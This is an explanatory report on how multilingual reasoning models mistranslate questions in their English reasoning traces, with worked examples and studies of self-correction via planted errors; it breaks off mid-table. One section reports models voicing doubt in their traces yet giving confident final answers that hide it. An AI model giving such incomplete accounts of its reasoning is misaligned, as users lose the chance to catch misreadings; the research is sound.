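# Translation errors in the reasoning of multilingual AI models, and the wrong answers they cause

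## What does a reasoning model do with a question that is not in English?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. These steps are called the reasoning trace, and the text the model then writes for the user is called the final response. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early reasoning models, and nearly all the leading models of 2026 work this way.

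Reasoning traces can run to tens of thousands of tokens. They help most in mathematics and science, where the model can try an approach, check it and start again. When a question is in Swahili or Korean, the trace is usually in English, although the model answers in the language of the question. The model therefore has to translate the question into English before it can do most of the reasoning, and it may change or lose a number, a term, a relation or a condition. This is a trace translation error, and it can make the answer wrong even if every later step is correct.

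*Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a small error from a system that looks up answers in German documents. When asked in German about the river Südask, the system answered "Sudask" after reasoning in English but kept the umlaut after reasoning in German. A lost umlaut seldom matters, but losing "half" or "per day" from a word problem can change the answer.

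### Understanding, reasoning, responding

*Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) divides the process of answering a question into three stages. In the understanding stage, the model renders the meaning of the question in the dominant language of its reasoning trace, typically English. It then reasons in that language. Finally, it writes a response in the language of the question, based on both the question and the trace.

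The notation shows that the original question stays available to the model throughout. The model can return to the Swahili wording halfway through a trace, and some traces quote it. By the last stage, the trace often already contains a candidate answer, so in a mathematics problem that stage may involve little more than putting a number into a sentence.

The three stages are a scheme for analysis and do not correspond to separate parts of the model. One network produces all of the text, token by token, and it may translate one clause and calculate something before translating the next. Kang and colleagues based the scheme on earlier observations that traces tend to begin by translating the question. The scheme is useful because one stage can fail while the others go well, so researchers can ask which stage failed. They call a failure at the first stage an understanding failure. This term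 covers more than trace translation errors, since a model can misunderstand a question without visibly mistranslating a phrase.

If the scheme is roughly right, a model's results in other languages depend heavily on how well it translates. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) concludes that when models learn to reason from English examples, their good scores in other languages may come from their ability to translate rather than from better reasoning in those languages.

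### Three places where a translation can fail

By the time a researcher marks an answer wrong, the question may have gone through more than one translation.

Most multilingual tests began as English questions, which people or translation programs then put into other languages. If the Telugu version of a problem contains a wrong number, a model that reads Telugu perfectly will still miss the expected answer because of the error in the test. Researchers usually treat the English original as the correct statement of the problem and use it as the reference translation when they compare other versions.

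This report is about the translation a model makes of the question inside its own reasoning trace. The model does this without being asked, often piece by piece as it starts work on the problem, and normally nobody checks the translation.

Some developers instead use a separate system to translate the question and give the model only the English version. If the translation contains a mistake, the model cannot correct it by checking the original wording, which it never received.

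All three faults can produce a wrong number in an English sentence. Depending on the fault, the fix is to correct the test, train the model better or improve the translation program. Telling the faults apart requires comparing the original question, the reference translation and the trace.

### The tests and the languages

Four tests recur in this research. MGSM (Multilingual Grade School Math) consists of 250 school word problems that human translators put into ten languages. PolyMath, also translated from English, has four levels of difficulty, from school mathematics ("low") through university and competition problems to olympiad and frontier mathematics ("top"). MMLU-ProX is a translation of a demanding English multiple-choice exam in many subjects into other languages, and it has a smaller edition, MMLU-ProX-Lite, that is cheaper to run. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice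 questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote it in English, so anyone who wants to use it in another language has to translate it.

The tests differ in how much there is to mistranslate, since a word problem offers more chances for error than an equation does. Kang and colleagues removed the formulas and numbers from three levels of PolyMath and found that ordinary language made up 88% of the low level, 46% of the medium and 61% of the high.

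Translated mathematics tests also seem to measure mainly mathematical ability, so a low score in Thai is not by itself evidence of a translation error. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) ranked six open models on MT-AIME24, a machine-translated set of competition problems, and on a comparable English competition. The two rankings were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.94, though six models are a small sample.

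Languages with a great deal of text available for training, such as English and German, are called high-resource, and those with little, such as Swahili and Telugu, are called low-resource. The boundary is a convention that varies between papers. Kang and colleagues count Thai and Bengali as "mid-resource", while *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (Yong, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2025) puts both in the low-resource group. The multilingual gap is the difference in accuracy between a model's best language and another language on the same questions. In the tests by Yong and colleagues, a 14-billion-parameter model named s1 solved 93% of MGSM in English, 85% in German and 56% in Swahili.

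### Where the English comes from

The s1 models also show how little training it takes to make a model reason in English. They are versions of Qwen2.5, a family of multilingual models from the Chinese company Alibaba, that were fine-tuned (trained further) on 1,000 science and mathematics problems with English traces from DeepSeek-R1. Yong and colleagues found that the original Qwen2.5 answered mathematics questions in the language of the question, even when the prompt contained eight worked examples in English. After fine-tuning, English dominated both the reasoning and the answers. In the four languages they examined closely (Japanese, Russian, Thai and Chinese), at least 92.5% of the sentences in the traces were in English only. Most of the other sentences quoted a phrase from the question.

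Training on a thousand examples changed which language Qwen2.5 tended to reason in. The model could already use English, and the training did not erase its Japanese. A model may therefore switch to English, and risk translation errors in its trace, even when it could have worked in the user's language.

The available training data favours reasoning in English. Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues report in *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) that the large majority of open datasets for teaching models to reason are only in English, and that the few with reasoning traces in other languages consist mostly of mathematics. The developers of many large open models do not disclose which languages their reasoning data contained.

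Reinforcement learning adds to the effect. The model attempts a problem many times, and training reinforces whatever led to the rewarded attempts. If the reward depends only on a correct final answer, and attempts in English succeed more often, training reinforces the use of English along with the mathematics. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work that explains the drift towards English this way.

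The habit can be hard to undo. Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, gave Qwen-3-8B some Japanese examples and then an explicit reward for reasoning in Japanese. After 15,000 training steps, only 6 of 192 traces contained any Japanese, all on tasks with instructions to produce Japanese output. A version of the same model that had first been trained on a large amount of Japanese text switched completely to reasoning in Japanese within a few hundred steps. Jinnai argues that a reward can only reinforce behaviour that already occurs occasionally, and that Qwen-3-8B never began to reason in Japanese spontaneously.

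English had an advantage before reasoning models existed. In 2022 Shi, Suzgun and colleagues, who also created MGSM, found that ordinary language models did better on multilingual mathematics when prompted to work step by step in English than in the language of the question. *DeepSEA* (2026), a set of tests in Southeast Asian languages, still shows an advantage for English, though a smaller one for Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro.

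### The models of 2026

Most recent models whose reasoning traces researchers can read still reason mainly in English. Mofakhami and colleagues gave non-English questions to Qwen3.5-4B, a small 2026 model that supports 201 languages, and measured how often it wrote its trace in the language of the question. Across six tests, the average ranged from 0.2% (on PolyMath) to 31%. Telling the model to think in the language of the prompt did not change the PolyMath figure.

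Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, found a similar result with the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. They told it to reason and answer in Arabic, but none of its reasoning traces were in Arabic at any of PolyMath's four levels. Its answers were mostly in Arabic, so a user who read only the final response would not see that the model had reasoned in English.

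Skorobogat and colleagues found the same split on MT-AIME24. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B reasoned in English 93 to 100% of the time, depending on the question's language, and so did the Chinese model GLM-4.7 for most languages.

There are exceptions, and they do not follow a simple rule:

- MiMo-V2-Flash, another Chinese model, reasoned in the language of the question between 33% and 100% of the time in the tests by Skorobogat and colleagues.
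- Qwen3-235B-Thinking reasoned mostly in English on their mathematics problems but entirely in the user's language on INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge.
- The medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-72B wrote all 15 of its Chinese traces in Chinese and 7 of 9 Japanese traces in Japanese, but all 7 Thai traces in English, according to *HealMed* (2026). The numbers are very small.

A model may also solve easy questions without translating them but translate harder ones. Shafique and Marchisio gave Bengali problems from PolyMath to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on R1's output. At the low difficulty level, 98% of its reasoning traces were in Bengali, compared with fewer than 2% at the medium level.

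A few developers now train models to reason in the user's language. The French company Mistral did this with Magistral for a handful of languages, but in tests by Mofakhami and colleagues, the share of its reasoning traces in the user's language fell from 72% for the best-resourced languages to 5% for the least-resourced. Mofakhami and colleagues' own small model, Tiny Aya L2-Thinker, stayed above 93% on every test, over 60 languages in all. Even the strongest of the larger models they compared, Command A+ and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did not always reason in the user's language.

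These percentages depend on how each study decides whether a trace matches the question's language. Mofakhami and colleagues use the predominant language of the trace. Jinnai counts a trace as Japanese if it contains a single character of hiragana, one of the Japanese scripts, so an English trace that quotes one word in hiragana would count. By that measure, 34% of Qwen-3-8B's traces on a Japanese version of GPQA are Japanese. The predominant language is a better guide to whether the model had to translate.

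### What outsiders can see of the trace

All these measurements need the full text of the trace, which the leading commercial models do not provide. The developer's blog post *what is reasoning* (2026) points out that open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them, do provide it.

No setting returns Claude's raw reasoning, according to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Thinking*. Users can get a summary written by a different model, but it is off by default on every model newer than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's programming interface also doesn't return the reasoning text of its models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers can request a summary, according to a passage from the interface's reference guide quoted in a support thread, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*.

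A summary of a model's reasoning is poor evidence of a trace translation error. It may not preserve the model's first translation of the question, and a second model writing the summary could correct a mistake or introduce one. A summary in Korean also does not prove that the model reasoned in Korean. Outsiders can therefore see when Claude or GPT-6 answers a question wrongly in Korean but correctly in English, but they cannot look up the sentence where the meaning changed. The direct evidence comes from open-weight models, especially the Qwen3 family and gpt-oss. How far it applies to the closed models depends on how those models learned to reason, which their developers have mostly not disclosed.

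## How does one mistranslated phrase become a wrong answer?

With an open-weight model, anyone can follow an error through the reasoning trace, from the phrase where it starts to the final answer. Kang and colleagues give an example in which Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model they tested, works on a Korean school problem. A candle melts by 2 centimetres for every hour it burns. How much shorter does it get between 1 p.m. and 5 p.m.? The correct answer is 4 × 2 = 8 centimetres.

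The trace opens with an English version of the problem in which the candle is a matchstick and loses 2 centimetres each minute. The remaining steps follow correctly from this version. The model calculates that there are 4 hours between 1 p.m. and 5 p.m., converts them into 240 minutes, checks the conversion by counting hour by hour, and multiplies 240 by 2 to get 480 centimetres, which is 60 times the correct answer.

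The model writes that this "seems like a lot" and goes back to the last sentence of the Korean text, which asks how many centimetres shorter the candle will be. It translates that sentence correctly, then repeats the calculation with 2 centimetres per minute and gets 480 again. In the part of the trace that Kang and colleagues print, the model never returns to the sentence that contains "every hour".

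Other wrong answers arise in much the same way. The model restates the question in English, takes the quantities and relations from the restatement, and calculates correctly with them. Most of its checks, such as redoing a multiplication, converting the units again or putting the answer back into an equation, do not involve the original wording. They can confirm that the answer follows from the equation, but not that the equation matches the Korean. *NUMCoT* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2024), a study of how language models handle numbers and units, made the same point about word problems before reasoning models appeared: if the conversion of a number or unit fails, sound later steps do not guarantee a correct answer.

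A sense of what is plausible can help, as it nearly did with the candle, but only when the wrong answer looks odd and the right one does not.

### 55 kittens instead of 40

*Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (Kang and Kim, 2026) gives an example in which a stronger model, gpt-oss-20b, works on a Swahili word problem. The Doubtfire sisters are driving home with 7 kittens from an animal shelter when their mother calls to say that the family's two cats have had kittens. Patchy has had three times as many kittens as the sisters adopted, and Trixie has had 12. How many kittens does the family have now?

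Patchy has 3 × 7 = 21 kittens, so the total is 7 + 21 + 12 = 40. The model answered 55. In its final response, it calculated that Patchy has 3 × 12 = 36 kittens and that the total is 7 + 36 + 12 = 55. The arithmetic is correct, and the model rightly included the kittens from the shelter in the total. Its only mistake was to apply "three times" to Trixie's kittens instead of the adopted ones. Checking whether the litter size is plausible would not help catch this mistake, since 21 kittens in one litter is hardly more believable than 36.

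The Swahili wording may have contributed to the error. The first sentence uses the verb *-chukua* for taking the kittens from the shelter, while the sentence about Patchy uses *-twaa*, another verb for taking. The model had to connect both phrases to the same seven animals, and the next number after the second phrase is Trixie's 12.

Kang and Kim print only parts of the trace and omit the step where 12 replaces 7. The model may have written out a false translation of the sentence about Patchy or made a mistake while setting up the sum. The example is therefore clearly an understanding failure, but only probably a trace translation error.

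The printed parts do contain another mistranslation, in which the model takes "driving home" to mean that Doubtfire's sister runs a home for stray cats, but this does not affect the sum. The model also considers whether the seven animals from the shelter are adult cats, which would have been a reason to leave them out of the total, but concludes that they are kittens.

### Two hours of letter-writing

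In *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025) had models solve the same problems once in English and once in the language of the question. They illustrate an error "lost in translation" with a Hindi problem they gave to QwQ-32B, an older reasoning model from the Qwen family. Mike had 5 pen pals but no longer writes to 2 of them. The others each send him 2 letters a week, each 5 pages long, and Mike does the same in return. He writes a page in 6 minutes. How many hours a week does he spend writing?

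The expected answer is 3 people × 2 letters × 5 pages × 6 minutes = 180 minutes, or 3 hours. QwQ-32B got 3 hours when it reasoned in Hindi and 2 hours when it reasoned in English.

Saji and colleagues attribute the wrong answer to one sentence in the English trace, which says Mike sends 2 letters each week when he should send 2 letters to each person. That mistake alone would give an answer of 1 hour, because two letters a week come to 10 pages and 60 minutes. The model's answer of 2 hours requires 4 letters, so it must have misread something else as well. The next lines of the trace raise the possibility that "he does the same in return" means Mike also receives letters and has to write responses. This is a likely explanation, since two letters and two replies would make 4 letters, 20 pages and 2 hours. It is a reconstruction, because the printed trace ends before the calculation.

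The Hindi question is itself ambiguous. In the English version, "each" applies to the people, who each send 2 letters. In the Hindi version, *pratyek* ("each") comes directly before *saptah* ("week") and most naturally modifies it, so the sentence means that they send 2 letters each week. This reading leaves unclear whether every pen pal sends two letters or the three of them send two between them. Saji and colleagues produced the Hindi version with a translation program and checked it by hand, so the ambiguity probably arose during that process.

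The Hindi trace supports this reading of the problem. The model writes there that each week Mike sends 2 letters to each person, using *pratyek* twice where the question uses it once. Saji and colleagues say that the Hindi reasoning avoided the error because it involved no translation. But the model did restate the question, and in doing so added the word that leads to the expected answer. Part of the fault may therefore lie in the translated test question. The English reasoning was still wrong, because the two readings of the Hindi give 3 hours and 1 hour, not 2.

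### What the errors damage

The printed traces contain several kinds of error, which differ in the part of the question that they change.

| Part of the question | Meaning of the original | Meaning in the trace or answer | Example from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | 2 cm every hour | 2 cm every minute | Kang and colleagues |
| Technical term | the digits 2, 5 and 1 | repeating periods of 2, 5 or 1 | Kang and colleagues |
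| Referent | three times the adopted kittens | three times Trixie's kittens | Kang and Kim |
| "Each" or "in total" | 2 letters for each pen pal | 2 letters a week | Saji and colleagues |
| Condition | 1 orange is bad | left out | Kang and colleagues |

Kang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a Swahili problem in which one orange was bad. The model ignored that condition and answered wrongly. A missing condition can be harder to spot than a wrong word for someone who checks only the English restatement, because it may read perfectly well without the condition.

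The categories overlap. "Three times as many as the sisters adopted" is both a comparison and a reference to something mentioned earlier, and the model kept the "three times" but compared Patchy's litter with the wrong group. The model did not reverse a comparison in any of these traces, for example by writing "more than" instead of "less than". The closest case comes from ordinary translation. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models* that a model translated "five out of six unsafe signals" into a Chinese phrase that means six out of five.

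In all five rows the model had the digits it needed. The 7, the 12 and the 2 centimetres appear unchanged in the English, and the errors are in the words that specify what a number counts or what to do with it. Even in the case of the missing orange, the translation left out a whole condition rather than miscopying a number. The model gets the digits right partly because MGSM, the source of the problems in PolyMath's easiest level, writes numbers with the digits 0 to 9 in every language, so the model can copy them without translating.

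### Large numbers and unfamiliar digits

Numbers often do need translating outside such tests. English groups large numbers by thousands (thousand, million, billion), while Chinese groups them by ten thousands, with *wan* for 10,000 and *yi* for 100 million. Translating *yi* as "billion" therefore makes a number ten times too large.

Tang and colleagues at Huawei's translation centre tested nine models on numbers from real business texts. When the models translated from Chinese into English, they got 99% of decimals right on average but only 78% of numbers with large units. The results ranged from 11% for BLOOMZ-7B-MT to 99% for GLM-4-9B-Chat, and the larger models did not always do better.

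One of Tang and colleagues' test sentences describes a company with revenue of 100 billion dollars, a profit of 50 million, assets of 350 billion and cash of 13.4 billion. Llama-3.1-8B gave the revenue as 10 billion, the assets as 35 billion and the cash as 3.4 billion. Even Llama-3.1-405B, which is about fifty times as large, gave the assets as 3.5 trillion. Google Translate got every number right, but its English sentence dropped the words "net profit" and left the 50 million attached to the revenue. Tang and colleagues' measure would count this as a success because it checks only the numbers, even though a reader couldn't reliably work out the profit margin from the sentence.

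Writing out the conversion did not reliably prevent mistakes. When Tang and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to translate the numbers step by step before the rest of the sentence, it converted 350 billion into 35.5 billion and then copied that figure into the finished translation. The early error carried through, as the wrong unit did in the candle problem.

Xu and colleagues found a related weakness when they asked models to turn numbers written in words into digits. The version of ChatGPT available at the time converted all 400 English examples correctly but only 61% of the Chinese ones. The Chinese model ChatGLM-Turbo did better in Chinese (81%) than in English (61%), so the difference does not come from Chinese itself.

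None of the models in these two studies was a reasoning model, and most are now at least two years old. They were also tested on translation or conversion, not on solving problems. The results show that large units are a likely source of error, but not how often the reasoning models of 2026 make such errors.

Indian number formatting groups digits in pairs to the left of the last three, so 922,436 becomes 9,22,436. The words *lakh* (100,000) and *crore* (10 million) follow this grouping. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested the Indian grouping and several European formats on bare arithmetic. Accuracy was generally lower than with the American format, and it fell further when the model had to write its answer in the same format as the question. Still, they conclude that most models, with the exception of Gemini 2.5 Pro, can largely treat such numbers like unformatted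 ones. They did not test *lakh* and *crore*, which pose the same problem for a translator as *wan* and *yi*.

Unfamiliar digits caused far more trouble. Reddy and colleagues wrote 336 sums in 20 other scripts, including Bengali, Thai and Telugu, and gave them to four large models, among them Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. Accuracy dropped by about 66 to 87% on average. Yet when the task was only to convert a number into the digits 0 to 9, the same models were right 77 to 92% of the time. Evidently, a model that can translate a number won't necessarily do so correctly in the middle of a calculation. However, the researchers did not prompt the models to reason step by step, and a model that first writes the sum out in familiar digits might do much better.

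Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, name Bengali numerals as the main reason Google's Gemma models did poorly in Bengali on the MGSM test. But low scores with such numerals do not always mean that a model misread the question. According to Reddy and colleagues, the same study attributes much of the gap between languages to translation faults in the test and to how researchers extracted the answers.

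### Technical terms

A technical term often implies a rule of calculation, so a wrong term can lead the model to solve a different problem. Kang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a Swahili competition problem in which the goal is to find the smallest n for which a fraction m/n, in lowest terms and smaller than 1, has the digits 2, 5 and 1 in a row in its decimal expansion. The answer is 127, because 32/127 = 0.2519… and no smaller denominator works.

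The model did not recognise *tarakimu*, the Swahili word for "digits". It guessed that the decimal had a repeating cycle of length 2, 5 or 1, then that it had all three, and returned to "periods" after quoting the full Swahili again. If a cycle of any of these lengths were enough, the answer would be 3, since 1/3 = 0.333… repeats a single digit, and a model could prove that answer without making a mistake in the proof.

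Another of their examples is a physics question about a beam of electrons hitting a screen. Where the wave function is 1, observers count 100 flashes a minute. The question asks for the intensity where the wave function is 4, 2 and −2. Intensity is proportional to the square of the wave function, so the answers are 1,600, 400 and 400 flashes a minute. In the Swahili version, "wave function" is *kazi ya mawimbi*, and *kazi* is the everyday word for work. The reasoning from the model, gpt-oss-20b, included guesses that the phrase meant potential energy or the work done by the wave, and that the word for the flashes meant force or electric current.

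Without the term, the model no longer has a cue to square anything. Simple proportion would give 400, 200 and −200, but the number of flashes can't be negative. The wording of the Swahili test may also have contributed to the error, as with the pen pals.

Models can also mistranslate names and abbreviations. *Automatic Fact-checking in English and Telugu* (2025) describes a model that had to check a Telugu claim against material containing BRO, the English acronym of an organisation, and translated the acronym as "brother". With that reading, evidence about the organisation no longer seems relevant to the claim. This error occurred in fact-checking rather than in the reasoning trace of a mathematics problem, but the mechanism is similar.

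### When a mistranslation does no harm

A mistranslation can turn a candle into a matchstick, or a drive home into a home for stray cats, without changing the answer to a school word problem. The answer depends on the quantities and how they relate to each other, and the objects are mostly there to make a story. But confusing a candle with a matchstick would matter in a question about how candles burn.

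Even an error in a relation does not always change the result. In the kitten problem, let *a* be the number of adopted kittens and *t* the number Trixie had. The correct total is *a* + 3*a* + *t*, or 4*a* + *t*. The model in effect calculated *a* + 3*t* + *t*, or *a* + 4*t*. The two totals match whenever *a* equals *t*. If the sisters had adopted 12 kittens instead of 7, the model would have given the correct answer, 60, and nobody looking only at that answer would have suspected a misunderstanding.

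In the candle problem, reading "hour" as "minute" always makes the answer wrong, because it multiplies the result by 60 however long the candle burns. In the pen pal problem, "2 letters in total" is harmless only if Mike has a single pen pal.

An error can also cancel out, depending on what the user calculates from the translation. Llama-3.1-8B made both the company's revenue and its assets ten times too small, so a question about the ratio of assets to revenue would still get the right answer, 3.5. But the profit was correct, so the profit margin would come out as 0.5% instead of 0.05%.

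On a multiple-choice test such as MMLU-ProX, which gives up to ten options per question, a model that has misunderstood a question may still pick the right answer by luck. The options can also expose a mistake. If a model arrives at 480 centimetres and no option is close, the mismatch is a reason to reread the question.

Kang and Kim count a misunderstanding as an understanding failure only if it affects the solution, and they look for such failures only among wrong answers. This suits a study of why models fail, but it excludes mistranslations that still lead to correct answers, as in the imaginary case with 12 adopted kittens.

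## Does the model notice and correct its own mistranslation?

A model sometimes corrects its own mistranslation by rereading the original question or by inferring the right meaning from the rest of the problem. QwQ-32B did the latter when it supplied a second "each" in the Hindi letter-writing problem. The studies so far do not measure how often these corrections prevent a wrong answer.

### Going back to the original wording

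*Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* describes a pattern in the s1 models' reasoning that it calls "quote-and-think". In an otherwise English trace, the model quotes a few words of the question and then works out in English what they mean. The example is a Japanese school problem about a robe that takes 2 rolls of blue fibre and half as much white fibre, for a total of 2 + 1 = 3 rolls.

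The difficult phrase is *sono hanbun*, "half of that", because the reader has to work out what "that" refers to. The model quotes the clause and translates it clumsily as white fibres "the half amount". It then checks whether *sono* refers to the blue fibre and concludes that it does. Next, it makes up a different Japanese phrase, with two rolls of white fibre and half as much again, and notes that this phrase is not in the question.

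Yong and colleagues take the comparison as evidence that the model is interpreting the Japanese itself, not just an English version it made beforehand. Their own English translation of the question, printed for readers, has "half of the white fiber", which loses the link to the blue fiber, so the model interpreted this phrase more accurately than they translated it.

They also made the model reason about the robe in Japanese. This time it considered an answer of 2.5 rolls, wrote that the wording was a little confusing, and went back to the original text. It settled on 3, reasoning that *sono hanbun* probably refers to the quantity just before it.

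The model's habit of quoting text and then reasoning about it probably comes from the 1,000 English traces used to train Qwen2.5 into s1. The pattern appears in 68.3% of those traces, and at least half of the quotations come straight from the question. Yong and colleagues conclude that the model learned to quote in English and carried the habit over to other languages. The data fit that conclusion, but only a comparison with a model trained on traces without quotations could confirm it.

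Quoting repairs a mistranslation only if the model picks the right phrase and interprets it correctly on the second reading. In the candle problem, the model went back to the wrong sentence. In the problem about decimal digits, it quoted the entire Swahili question and still did not interpret *tarakimu* correctly. Yong and colleagues studied quoting only in languages that s1 handles fairly well, so quoting may be less useful in Swahili or Telugu.

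Another of their experiments gives a rough idea of how much a second look helps. After the model finished its trace, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. The 14-billion-parameter s1 model's average score on MGSM went from 80.9% to 81.0%. Its score rose from 55.6% to 57.2% in Swahili and fell from 59.6% to 58.0% in Telugu. The 32-billion-parameter model gained 4 points in Swahili and about 3 in Telugu, but each language has only 250 questions, so 4 points is ten questions.

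### Doubts that the user never sees

A model that is unsure of a phrase may write that it is unsure. Kang and Kim measured how often this happens when a misunderstanding leads to a wrong answer. They gave four models the easiest level of PolyMath in ten languages, then had GPT-5.5 read the final response to every question a model got wrong and pick out the responses that showed a critical misunderstanding of the question. There were 358 from Qwen3-4B, 292 from Qwen3-8B, 92 from gpt-oss-20b and 59 from gpt-oss-120b.

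Next, gpt-oss-120b searched the traces and the final responses separately for explicit doubt about the question's wording, translation or meaning. Stock phrases such as "let me understand the problem" and wrong restatements of the question did not count. Kang and Kim found that the trace often contained doubt but the final response was confident.

The kitten problem is one of these cases. In its trace, gpt-oss-20b called the Swahili phrase for the seven kittens ambiguous and wrote that it needed to decide which interpretation was correct. It mentioned neither point in its final response.

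The printed parts of the trace contain no doubts about "three times", the phrase that led to the wrong total. Doubts in a trace can therefore indicate that the model has difficulty with the language but not show where the mistake is.

Most users see only the final response. A Swahili speaker could have told the model what the phrase about the kittens meant, but the response looked just like a correct answer. One sentence stating how the model had read the question would have given the user a chance to correct the misreading.

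These figures cover only wrong answers, so doubt could be common among failures and still be useful. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to know where the error is, which is simplest if they insert it themselves.

### Planting errors in the trace

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, did this with nine open-weight models. They used 600 competition mathematics problems that all the models could solve, plus 231 science and 326 logic problems chosen the same way. They cut each correct trace at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and changed it there. Some changes were harmless, some added noise such as a paragraph from Wikipedia, and some added a wrong step or a false mathematical fact. The model then continued from the altered trace eight times, and a problem counted as a recovery if at least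 five of the eight answers were correct.

The models recovered in most cases, and often in nearly all. Larger models did better, and changes early in the reasoning did more harm than late ones. The strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps, with some of their own reasoning in between.

One problem asks for a two-digit number such that putting a 5 in front of it gives 12 less than nine times the number. The researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying by 9. The model replied "Wait, no, that's not quite right", fixed the error by restating what the problem said, and carried on correctly.

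Doubt seems to play a part in how models recover from disturbances to their reasoning. In undisturbed traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. That share rose sharply after a disturbance and returned to normal within about five sentences. The share was slightly higher in traces that ended in a correct answer. When von Recum and colleagues had another model reword the trace without changing its content, most of the doubt disappeared, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change.

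But making a model express doubt did little against false content. On the logic problems, adding "Wait" after an early insertion raised the recovery rate by only about 1 percentage point when the insertion was a wrong step or a false fact, perhaps because the models already recovered from most of these. It raised the rate by about 20 points when the insertion was the start of an unrelated train of thought.

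These results are encouraging, but a planted error differs from a mistranslation. The models had already solved every problem, so they understood the questions. Another language model had written the false steps, and the prompt gave the correct information in a language the models read well. A model that mistranslates a Swahili condition has to check its translation against the same Swahili text it misread.

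### Planting a false version of the question

Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to a mistranslation in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*. They inserted reasoning steps that restated a multiple-choice question's answer options incorrectly. Some steps moved each option to the next letter, so that option A's text appeared under B. Others put a mistake in the option the model had first chosen. The prompt still contained the original options. Six models continued from these steps on GPQA Diamond and on 88 questions from MMLU, an older general-knowledge test.

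Xiong and colleagues counted a case as consistent if the model rejected the false restatement and kept its conclusion, or accepted the restatement and changed its conclusion to match. On GPQA, the models were consistent in 46% to 58% of cases on average. In the other cases, a model might accept the false options but keep its old answer, or point out the mistake but still change its conclusion. The score is not a recovery rate, because it counts both models that recovered from the error and models that were misled by it. It does show that what a model writes about the question often does not determine its conclusion.

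The phrasing of the false step also mattered. Consistency on GPQA was between 29% and 46% when the shifted options were presented as an ordinary step forward, and between 40% and 69% when they were presented as a second check. Xiong and colleagues suggest that models sometimes ignore an ordinary step and continue their earlier reasoning, while a step that announces a revision makes them reconsider.

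False restatements shaped a model's conclusion more reliably when it accepted them near the start of the trace, and explicit corrections worked better near the end. Mistranslations tend to occur in the opening lines, where an accepted error has more influence, but a model that notices its mistake late can still recover.

### Planting errors in other languages

Both of those studies used English questions. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used MGSM questions in 11 languages for *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They made the models reason in the language of the question, changed one number in the last sentence of the trace, and checked whether the final answer changed.

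For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the change reduced accuracy by 16% relative to its original level in English, and by 63% to 75% in nine other languages. Accuracy in Telugu was already too low to fall much. The model gave the planted number as its answer in 12% of the English cases, compared with 40% to 61% in the other languages.

The other models do not consistently check their work better in English. The 7-billion-parameter version copied the planted number in 56% of English cases, about as often as in most other languages. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model copied it less often in Chinese (7%) than in English (24%). The two Qwen3 models seldom copied it in any language. Zhao and colleagues think this may be because the models had seen the test questions in training.

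The experiment is also limited because it puts the error in the last sentence. A wrong number there tests whether the model copies a stated conclusion, whereas a mistranslation changes the problem at the beginning, and the reasoning that follows is consistent with the changed problem. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) warns that an explicit final line such as "The answer is X" can distort experiments of this kind, at least in open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

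Zhao and colleagues also swapped whole traces between languages. They gave a 14-billion-parameter model a question in one language and a trace it had written for the same question in another, then told it to answer directly. The model answered 40% of Chinese questions correctly with Telugu traces, and 87% of Telugu questions with Chinese traces. With English questions and Swahili traces, it solved 33%, not much more than the 26% it solved when both were in Swahili. A readable question did not make up for a poor trace, though the model had no opportunity to reason further and repair the trace.

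None of these experiments inserted a mistranslated condition into the English reasoning trace for a Swahili or Korean question and then let the model continue. This would directly test whether models correct such errors, and it would be easy to do with the same methods.

### Cause or symptom?

The mistranslated sentence may not be what causes the wrong answer. The model might misread the question before it writes anything, and the sentence might only reflect that misreading. Correcting the sentence would then not be enough to fix the answer. The model might also work out the answer directly from the original wording, so that the English steps have little effect on the answer.

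Models can reach an answer before they write out the steps, which researchers call latent reasoning. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning traces short at regular intervals and made the model answer immediately. With no trace at all, accuracy on MGSM was around 20% in English, French and Chinese.

Let *a*(*r*) be the accuracy when the model has a fraction *r* of its reasoning trace. Let *g*(*r*) be the share of those correct answers that already appear in that part of the trace, where the model could copy them. The latent reasoning score is the area under the curve *a*(*r*) × (1 − *g*(*r*)) as *r* goes from 0 to 1. A high score means the model often answers correctly before it has written the answer down. The scores below are for two Qwen models trained on R1's output. The AIME problems are translated from an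 American mathematics competition.

| Language | 7B model, MGSM | 32B model, MGSM | 32B model, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
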